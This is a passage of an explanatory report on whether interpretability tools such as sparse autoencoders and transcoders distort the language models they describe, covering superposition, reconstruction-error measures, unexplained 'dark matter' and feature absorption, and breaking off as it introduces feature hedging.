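# Do interpretability tools distort the models they describe?

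## What do interpretability tools do, and when is a simplification a distortion?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. It exists because nobody writes the procedures that such a network follows. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Much of the interest comes from people who work on AI safety, because a model may behave well in every test for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, and looking inside might reveal this.

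A model's internals are numbers that people can't read directly, so interpretability tools turn them into something people can understand, such as a score, a list, a diagram or a paragraph of English. Each tool relies on assumptions about what the numbers contain. If an assumption is wrong, the output can describe the model poorly while looking just as clear. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and how much it matters.

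### Activations, layers and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It does this through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a lay introduction from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. In Pythia-70M, a very small model that researchers use for experiments, each list has 512 entries.

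Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to a running total. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the rule is:

activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token to another, so the activation at "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, and much of the transformation of information and recall of facts seems to happen there. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A late activation is therefore the sum of the earlier layers' contributions, and researchers can split it into those parts.

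A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so assigning one meaning to each entry, or neuron, mostly fails. Most current tools instead describe activations in terms of features and rely on the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and may use, such as "this text is in French". According to the hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the entries, and the patterns add up when several features are present. A feature's strength is then how far the activation extends along its pattern. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since it holds in some settings and researchers have found counterexamples in others.

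### Three features in two numbers

A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but written language has far more than 512 properties worth tracking. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored how a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they called superposition.

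A case small enough to draw comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take an activation of just two numbers and three features, A, B and C, whose strengths are never negative. Give each feature an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If A is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, the activation is (1, 0). We read a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results. The readings are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The two negative readings are interference, which arises because the arrows overlap. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the interference and gives 1, 0, 0. The same works for B alone or C alone, at any strength, so two numbers can hold three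 features without loss when only one is present at a time.

The readings become inaccurate when features are active at the same time. With A and B both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. With all three at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method of reading it can distinguish all three features being active from none being active.

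How much of a problem this is depends on how rare the features are. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on about three tokens in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained tiny networks to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare enough, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

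The ReLU also matters. Shi and colleagues consider a still smaller case, in which a single number represents two features. They show that no purely linear reading recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A reading with a ReLU recovers about 99% when each feature occurs one time in a hundred.

These calculations all concern toy models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove superposition, because this can happen even when the features don't overlap. If two features lie at right angles to each other but are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

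### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, it should be possible to recover those directions from the activations. Researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to do this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that each activation is a sum of a few unknown vectors, the network's true features. They aim to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for each of these vectors.

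An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a second list c, usually much longer. The decoder rebuilds the activation from c, and x̂ is the rebuilt version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary, and each entry of c is one latent's activity. The ReLU makes each latent either zero (off) or positive (on), and b shifts the point at which each one switches on. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for both steps, while many later SAEs learn a separate one for each. Many papers call these units features. This report calls them latents because people use "feature" for several different ideas, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and because whether latents match the model's features is part of the dispute.

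Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the gap between the activation and its rebuilt version. It measures only accuracy, and many different dictionaries can make it small. The second term is the summed activity of all the latents, multiplied by α, a number the researcher picks. It favours rebuilding each activation from few latents. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly (its average is called L0), but a count changes in whole-number jumps and gives training no useful gradient, so they use the sum instead. Because the sum also penalises strength, latents tend to come out weaker than they should. Researchers also hold each direction at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the activities, stretch the directions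 to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

The three arrows show what the second term contributes. One dictionary could have three latents pointing along A, B and C, and another could have four pointing right, left, up and down. Both rebuild any single-feature activation exactly. But when B alone is present at strength 1, the first dictionary uses one latent at 1.0, while the second uses "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, a total of 1.37. The penalty favours the dictionary that matches the features because the features in this example are rare and separate. In a real model, nobody knows in advance whether they are, and the penalty applies either way.

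### Probes, transcoders, graphs and text

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. The researcher has to think of the property first and needs labelled examples. The main attraction of an SAE is that it requires neither, but someone must work out afterwards what each latent responds to.

A transcoder resembles an SAE but has a harder task. It predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, using a small number of active latents, so that it can replace the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

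Researchers build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for some of a model's layers, which lets them trace how latents affect one another. An attribution graph shows those influences, and their effect on the output, for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe the underlying plan as finding the features first and then the circuits through which they interact.

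The newest tools produce ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a text description, and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. The pair scores higher when the reconstructed activation is closer to the original.

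### What makes a description legible

Interpretability researchers often say they want *legible* descriptions of models, meaning descriptions a person can read and reason with. A legible description can still be false. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), most interpretability work recovers meaning after training: a researcher probes, decomposes or decodes an activation, and a human then names the result. Choosing a probe determines in advance what to look for, and choosing an SAE determines what sort of parts there can be. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) says more generally that every such method involves choosing some combination of representation, query, intervention and readout before it yields an explanation. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), the political scientist James C. Scott uses "legible" to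 describe what states achieve by imposing surnames, road numbers and single-species forests on places whose own arrangements officials cannot read.

Simplifying is not in itself a fault in an SAE or a graph, since a complete printout of a model's numbers would omit nothing but would not explain the model. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) apply the statistician George Box's remark, that all models are wrong but some are useful, to explanations of AI. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) traces the tension between fidelity and comprehensibility to 1995 work on decision trees and lists of rules.

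A simplification becomes a distortion when relying on it would lead someone to believe something false about the model, on a question the description is meant to answer. So the same description can be harmless for one purpose and misleading for another.

### Omission, substitution and invention

An invented example helps distinguish the three kinds of distortion. A small network in a French warehouse reads shipping labels to determine which parcels need a customs form. We know exactly how this network works, which is never true of a large model. It derives the country from the city, then checks whether that country is in the European Union. Separately, it requires a form for anything marked as an antique.

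An omission leaves out real structure, as when a description includes the city, the country and the EU check but not the antiques rule. That description is enough to explain why a parcel to Zurich needs a form, but an auditor who uses it to check whether anything other than the destination can trigger a form will get the wrong answer.

Substitution replaces the model's own units or steps with others that give the same result. Suppose the description links each city directly to a decision, Zurich to "form" and Lyon to "no form", without including the country. Every decision is correct, but if someone changed the network's internal record of the country from Switzerland to Italy, the decision would flip, and nobody could have predicted that from the description.

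Invention means describing structure that the network doesn't have. Suppose one label, a parcel to Lyon from a sender named Dubois, appears thousands of times in the data because staff use it to test the printer. If the description contains a special unit for that label, but the network treats it like any other parcel to Lyon, the unit is an invention.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes faithfulness, or whether a tool captures the model's true mechanisms, from simplicity, or whether it captures them cleanly. A tool might split one smooth range of values into hundreds of separate latents and still be faithful. Olah thinks this makes the description harder to understand, but he is more worried about descriptions that are unfaithful.

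### Why a low error rules out none of them

The standard check on a dictionary or a transcoder is to measure its error on a large sample of ordinary text. Researchers often express this error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. Although a high FVU certainly indicates a problem, a low one is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

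Omitting rare structure barely changes an average error, even though that structure may be exactly what an investigator is looking for. If antiques appear on one label in 100,000, and leaving out the rule for them adds a squared error as large as the total variance on each such label, the omission raises the FVU by a thousandth of a percentage point.

Substitution can mislead because different procedures can agree on everything in the sample. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same ordered list by quite different steps. Even a perfect score does not show that the procedures are the same. With the encoder given above, the four latents pointing right, left, up and down rebuild every possible activation exactly, including those where features coincide. The three latents that match the true features recover coinciding features at the wrong strength, so the wrong dictionary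 has the lower error.

Olah partly defends transcoders. A transcoder has to match the model's state after each replaced layer, not only at the end. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. Matching each layer makes it much harder for a transcoder to substitute a different computation for the model's, but it doesn't rule out errors within a layer.

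Olah's own experiment is a case of invention. The model is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input exactly, using two ReLU units per number. A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly those units. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that responds to that input and reproduces it, though the layer does not treat that input specially. The training objective encourages this because using one latent instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty while the output stays accurate. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and a toy model cannot show how often real transcoders do this. But the experiment does show that a transcoder can have low error and still contain invented structure.

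Text-producing readers can have the same problem, because they are scored only on how well the activation can be reconstructed from their text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. They report explanations that get the theme right but the details wrong, such as naming a specific king when the passage mentioned only his dynasty.

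Better evidence has to come from outside the sample the tool was fitted to. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from lowest to highest. The first is that the activation contains some information about the feature. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can recover the feature's value accurately, and the third is that the method has identified the feature's actual direction. The fourth is that putting the rebuilt activation back into the model preserves the model's behaviour. The fifth is that intervening to change the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth is that the account correctly predicts what will happen, both inside the model and in its output, in cases it was not fitted to.

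In the warehouse, tests of this last sort would be easy to run. A researcher could overwrite the country and see whether the decision changes, or feed in labels for goods that the sample never contained. They could also alter one letter of the Dubois label and check whether this changes anything inside the network that the same edit to any other sender's label would not.

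## How much of a model do sparse dictionaries leave out, and what is in the remainder?

Omission is easier to measure in an SAE than substitution or invention. Subtracting the rebuilt activation from the original leaves the part the dictionary did not capture, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call dark matter in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. How large it looks depends a good deal on the measure, and the most common measure can make a large remainder look tiny.

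### Measuring what is missing

Researchers usually report FVU together with L0, because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. A dictionary that can use 500 latents per token will reconstruct activations more accurately than one limited to 50, but a description with 500 parts is much harder to read.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, and on four tokens it equals (20, 1), (20, −1), (−20, 1) and (−20, −1). The average is (0, 0), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 20² + 1² = 401 from it, so the total variance is 401. If a dictionary rebuilds the first number perfectly but always gives zero for the second, the squared error is 1 on every token. The FVU is then 1/401, or about 0.25%, and the dictionary explains 99.75% of the variance. But if the second number encodes whether the text is in French, the dictionary has lost that information completely.

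Some real models come surprisingly close to this example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers lay along a single direction. The cause is a handful of enormous values, known as massive activations, which early layers write on certain tokens and which draw the model's attention to those tokens. SAEs rebuild this one direction almost perfectly, so a low FVU mostly reflects that success. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then for everything else the unexplained share is roughly:

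FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In the two-number example, w is 400/401, so the formula multiplies 1/401 by 401 and gives the correct answer, 100%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total-variance figure understated that error by a factor of about 890.

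Another check uses the model's loss instead of variance. Researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the loss rises. The loss is an average penalty for poor predictions, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares this increase with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 12.0 with zeros, but only to 2.5 with the SAE's reconstructions, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

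That sounds better than it is, because the comparison is with a model that has nearly stopped working. Expressing the loss in terms of training compute gives a more demanding comparison. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an OpenAI result in which inserting the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute.

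Neither measure shows whether a dictionary's individual latents are useful. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), researchers trained 15 dictionaries on one astronomy model and used them to steer it. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would work well.

### Bigger dictionaries and the floor

The natural response to a large remainder is to train a larger dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents on each token, so the researcher sets L0 directly. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* described the scaling as smooth and predictable, up to the 16 million latents of its GPT-4 dictionary.

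It was also slow. For dictionaries trained on GPT-4's activations, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where the error is on the same scale as the FVU and C is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute spent on training GPT-4. The exponent is so small that halving the second term takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. The first term never shrinks at all. They also fitted error against the number of latents and k together, and there the floor came down as k rose. So allowing more latents to be active lowers the error that extra width cannot remove, at the cost of a description with more parts.

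The same pattern also appears outside language models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs trained on numerical summaries of satellite observations. With an average of 16 active latents, increasing the dictionary size from 512 to 2,048 latents changed the fraction of variance explained by less than 0.01.

A floor in a fitted curve is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the curve is fitted to dictionaries that researchers have trained, and the floor is its prediction for dictionaries far larger than any of them. Even if the prediction is right, the curve does not explain why some error would remain. According to Engels and colleagues, Gao's team suspected that activations contain something denser than sparse features, such as random noise, which no list of a few active latents could capture. Some features may also vary along a curve, as the day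 of the year might run around a circle. A dictionary can always lower its error a little by adding another latent on such a curve, so it may use its extra latents there and never learn the rarer features.

Those rarer features matter most to anyone using a dictionary as an inventory of a model's knowledge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. O'Neill and colleagues report that the model could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton's team also found that, within groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it.

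This makes sense because leaving out a rare concept barely raises the average error. But if a dictionary of 34 million latents can lack a latent for a borough that the model can name, then an auditor who finds no latent for a rare and dangerous concept has very little evidence about whether the model has that concept.

### Predicting the error

Missing concepts of this kind should leave a pattern in the error. Engels and colleagues looked for one in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For the main experiments, they used existing SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each, since early tokens are easier to rebuild. That left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the other 97,000 to test them.

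They first tried to predict the size of the error with a linear formula, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. R², the share of the variation in error size that the formula accounts for, was between 70% and 95% for most dictionaries, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as which token it was or the length of the activation vector, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

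Next they tried to predict the full error vector, again using a linear formula. This is harder, and R² ranged from 15% to 72%, falling as the dictionaries became wider or used more latents at once. They also compared dictionaries token by token and found that larger ones mostly do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying the small dictionary's errors by a single constant predicted the large one's errors well.

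If a missing feature has its own direction, a linear formula can fully predict the error it leaves. In the earlier example with arrows A, B and C, suppose the activation also had a third number that held a fourth feature, D, and the dictionary had no latent for D. The error on every token would then be the third number, which a linear formula could copy straight from the activation.

Errors can also come from how an SAE encodes an activation, even when its dictionary is complete. As shown earlier, an SAE with latents for A, B and C still halves A and B when they coincide at strength 1, which leaves an error of (0.25, 0.43). No linear formula can predict this error, because one that gives zero for A alone and for B alone must also give zero for the two together.

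### The linear and nonlinear parts

Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear part, which the best linear formula can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. In the middle layers they studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider dictionaries had less linear error at a fixed L0, but the nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same fraction of the total variance. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width.

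They attribute the error to three sources: features that the dictionary has not learned yet, dense structure that no sparse dictionary could learn, and mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. Widening a dictionary adds features and shrinks only the linear part of the error, so the unlearned features are probably in that part. They suspect that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear part. If they are right, some of the dark matter is inaccuracy in what the dictionary does describe, rather than something missing from its description of the model.

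They tested the method on artificial data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, passed them through the SAE again, and added known amounts of noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built artificial activations from random directions instead of an SAE's latents, the method no longer worked as expected. It therefore depends on activations having a particular geometry, and it isn't certain that real ones do.

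The team ran several further tests of whether linear and nonlinear error differ. A vector's squared length is easy to predict linearly if the vector is a sum of rare features in nearly separate directions. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of nonlinear error was harder to predict than that of linear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer such features. The team also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.

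These differences all point the same way, but the gap between the new SAEs is modest. One leaves 54% of the linear error unexplained, which hardly shows that this error consists only of features that more latents could capture. If the nonlinear error consisted only of the original SAE's mistakes, one might also have expected a new SAE to do worse on it than it did.

Leaving out the nonlinear part of the error also hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction and inserted the result into Gemma 2 9B, performance recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added. They had little success in reducing the nonlinear part. A slower, more careful method of choosing which latents to activate cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs on the components that feed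 into the layer could predict 4 to 14% of it.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that public dictionaries were still missing many features in 2024. They don't show how many were missing, what those features represent, or whether the model uses them. A linear formula can find the directions in which an SAE falls short, but it doesn't identify what those directions mean.

### Are the errors worse than chance?

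Before Engels and colleagues studied SAE error, Wes Gurnee measured its effect on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. He replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction shifted the model's next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much as the random point did. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological because their size alone could not explain this difference. The worry was that SAEs might systematically lose information the model relies on.

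The objection to this is that a point chosen with every direction equally likely is not a fair comparison, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Most of a random nudge goes into directions in which real activations hardly vary, and it has little effect on the model. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, showed this for GPT-2. They generated random activations with the same average and the same pattern of variation as real ones, and found that moving towards those affected the model far more than moving in an arbitrary direction.

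Their own comparison also had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Moving from one activation towards another adds some of the second but also removes some of the first, and the removal causes much of the damage. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying that this made him less confident in part of it. The newer paper instead moves the activation along the difference between two *other* activations, either real or generated, which avoids deliberately subtracting any of the original.

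Lee and Heimersheim used this baseline to rerun Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions do much more harm than evenly random points. Most of the gap closed against the new baseline, and in layer 6 the reconstruction errors and the baseline had nearly the same effect. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which is a little too strong because the results varied considerably from layer to layer. Lee and Heimersheim say this variation remains unexplained.

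So the errors are probably not pathological in Gurnee's sense, but this doesn't show that they are mere noise. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some added and some subtracted. The fairer baseline is therefore a disturbance made of things the model represents. If SAE errors contained meaningful structure, we would expect them to do about as much harm as this baseline, as they do. The reply removes the suspicion that SAEs are unusually bad at keeping what matters, but the errors are still large and still affect the model's behaviour.

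Work by Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) suggests that the remainder contains something of value. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, they built artificial activations by adding up SAE latents. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small disturbances barely change the model's output. The artificial ones lacked these plateaus, even after the researchers matched several statistical properties of real latents. They concluded that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents". Something about which latents occur together, and how strongly, affects the model but is missing from a list of the latents.

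The other result comes from a grammar task. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls" rather than "assistants". The preliminary report *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found that, in a circuit for this task, removing SAE errors from the residual stream damaged performance far more than removing them from the attention and MLP outputs. A reader of the report suggested how useful information could end up in the errors. If the model stores an intermediate result weakly and across several dimensions, an SAE would need several latents to represent it and would gain very little accuracy in return, so training would leave it out. Another possibility is that removing the errors simply gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Checking whether the damage comes from the linear or the nonlinear part of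 the error would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody has done so yet. Errors of this kind also appear in circuit diagrams, as unexplained nodes.

### Newer and narrower dictionaries

The public dictionaries have improved since these experiments, though their headline scores need some care. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, and a Qwen Scope collection for Alibaba's Qwen models followed in 2026. Delisle and Tan checked how far massive activations flatter each of the main collections:

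| Collection | FVU outside the dominant direction, compared with reported FVU (median) |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 times |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen Scope, all activations | 98.8 times |
| Qwen Scope, without the most extreme activations | about 1.03 times |

The Qwen Scope figure looks alarming mostly because of which tokens were counted. Its developers left extreme activations out of training. Leaving them out of the evaluation too makes the two scores nearly equal, and removes about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers Delisle and Tan tested. For Gemma Scope 2, the error in the rest of the activation is typically about twice what the overall score suggests. The older collections that Engels and colleagues used perform well, so massive activations are unlikely to explain their findings.

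In Delisle and Tan's tests, standard SAEs with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, depending on the model. They also tried removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards, so that the SAE could use all its latents for everything else. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 1 to 5% in the other models. Most of the error remained, so the dominant direction had been hiding it more than causing it.

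O'Neill and colleagues narrowed the task by training SAEs only on medical text. They argue that a general dictionary uses its latents for whatever is common across all text. They trained on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (50 million tokens). At matching sparsity, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's, and the model lost less performance when the researchers inserted the reconstructions.

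The latents were also more specialised. The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. The examples that the researchers give from Gemma Scope, on the same sort of text, include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The unexplained remainder was smaller and harder to predict linearly. One would expect this from Engels and colleagues' account, because if the linear part of the error consists largely of features that didn't get a latent, freeing up latents should shrink that part first.

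O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that domain-specific SAEs of reasonable size "can truly learn all required features" for their domain, but their evidence doesn't show this. Lower linear error means that fewer of the features a linear formula can detect are missing, and a rare disease that comes up in a handful of questions would barely change that error. The London boroughs test would be more convincing here. One could take a long list of diseases that the model demonstrably knows about and count how many have a latent.

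Narrowing a dictionary to one domain also shifts its omissions to other domains. A medical dictionary is poorly suited to finding anything outside medicine, and an investigator who doesn't know what to look for in a model can't tell which domain to choose. Broad dictionaries also have this problem to some extent. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs trained on pretraining text failed to capture the features behind chat models' refusal of requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did.

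## Does the demand for sparsity change the features that are found?

A wider dictionary leaves less out, but the sparsest way to divide an activation into parts is not always the one the model uses. When the two differ, training the dictionary tends to produce the sparser one. The dictionary then substitutes different features for the model's, even if it rebuilds every activation exactly.

### A parent and a child

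Many features come in pairs where one implies the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, and a labrador is always a dog. The general feature is the parent, and the specific one is the child. The child is never active without the parent.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The model stores the parent, "starts with S", along w1 = (1, 0) and the child, "short", along w2 = (0, 1). The directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition to complicate matters. A faithful dictionary has one latent per feature:

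- latent 1: encoder (1, 0), decoder (1, 0)
- latent 2: encoder (0, 1), decoder (0, 1)

Now change one number in latent 1's encoder and one in latent 2's decoder:

- latent 1: encoder (1, −1), decoder (1, 0)
- latent 2: encoder (0, 1), decoder (1, 1)

| Active features | Activation | Share of tokens | Faithful latents | Altered latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
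| Parent only | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations with zero error. The faithful one has an L0 of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 and the altered one has an L0 of 0.4, so a sparsity penalty favors the altered one. Its latent 1 now fires on words that start with S, except "short", and its latent 2 supplies the S direction for that word. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption because the child's latent absorbs part of the parent.

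They also proved that training can reach absorption gradually. If the two altered numbers are −δ and δ instead of −1 and 1, the error stays at zero for any δ between 0 and 1, and the average summed activity is 0.5 − 0.1δ. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss.

In the proof, latent 2's decoder direction can be longer than one. Most SAEs don't permit this, but the result also holds when the direction is scaled back to length one. Latent 2 then has to be active at 1.41 when both features are present, which is still less than the faithful pair's total of 2, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

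Chanin and colleagues then trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent and left the two unrelated features intact. Absorption was only partial when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then stayed on when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. TopK SAEs have no penalty on activity, but they also absorbed features, because saving a latent in one place frees it to reduce the error elsewhere.

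The altered dictionary may be correct, because a model with two mutually exclusive features, "S-word other than 'short'" and "'short'", would produce exactly the same three activations. We can't tell which account is right from the activations alone, because that depends on what the later layers do with them.

### The word the S latent missed

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then prompted it for the first letter of a new word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. For each probe, they found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction matched it most closely.

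In one layer 3 dictionary, the best latent for S scored well as a detector, with an F1 of 0.81, where 1 would mean that it caught every S-word and nothing else. It stayed off for "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, was on instead. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the S probe (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's), but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

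The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test. So the model was using the same S direction for "short" as for other S-words, which is strong evidence that the exception came from the dictionary.

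They counted a token as a case of absorption when the probe was right, all the letter's main latents were off, and one other latent aligned with the probe dominated the effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that met these conditions. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates, and Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. Every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

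The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where the parent's latent is weak or where several latents share the absorbed direction. But it depends on thresholds that the researchers chose by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often cases are wrongly counted as absorption. The 0.35 figure also does not establish the rate for concepts in general, because it covers a single task and only the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Later layers were excluded because they have already moved the letter information to another token.

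Even a low rate of absorption matters if someone wants to use a latent as a detector. People usually interpret a latent by reading the passages where it is most active, but these don't reveal absorption, because the S latent's strongest examples do start with S. Finding the exceptions means checking inputs where the latent should have been active, which requires the labelled examples that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

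### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that a narrower dictionary causes a different problem.

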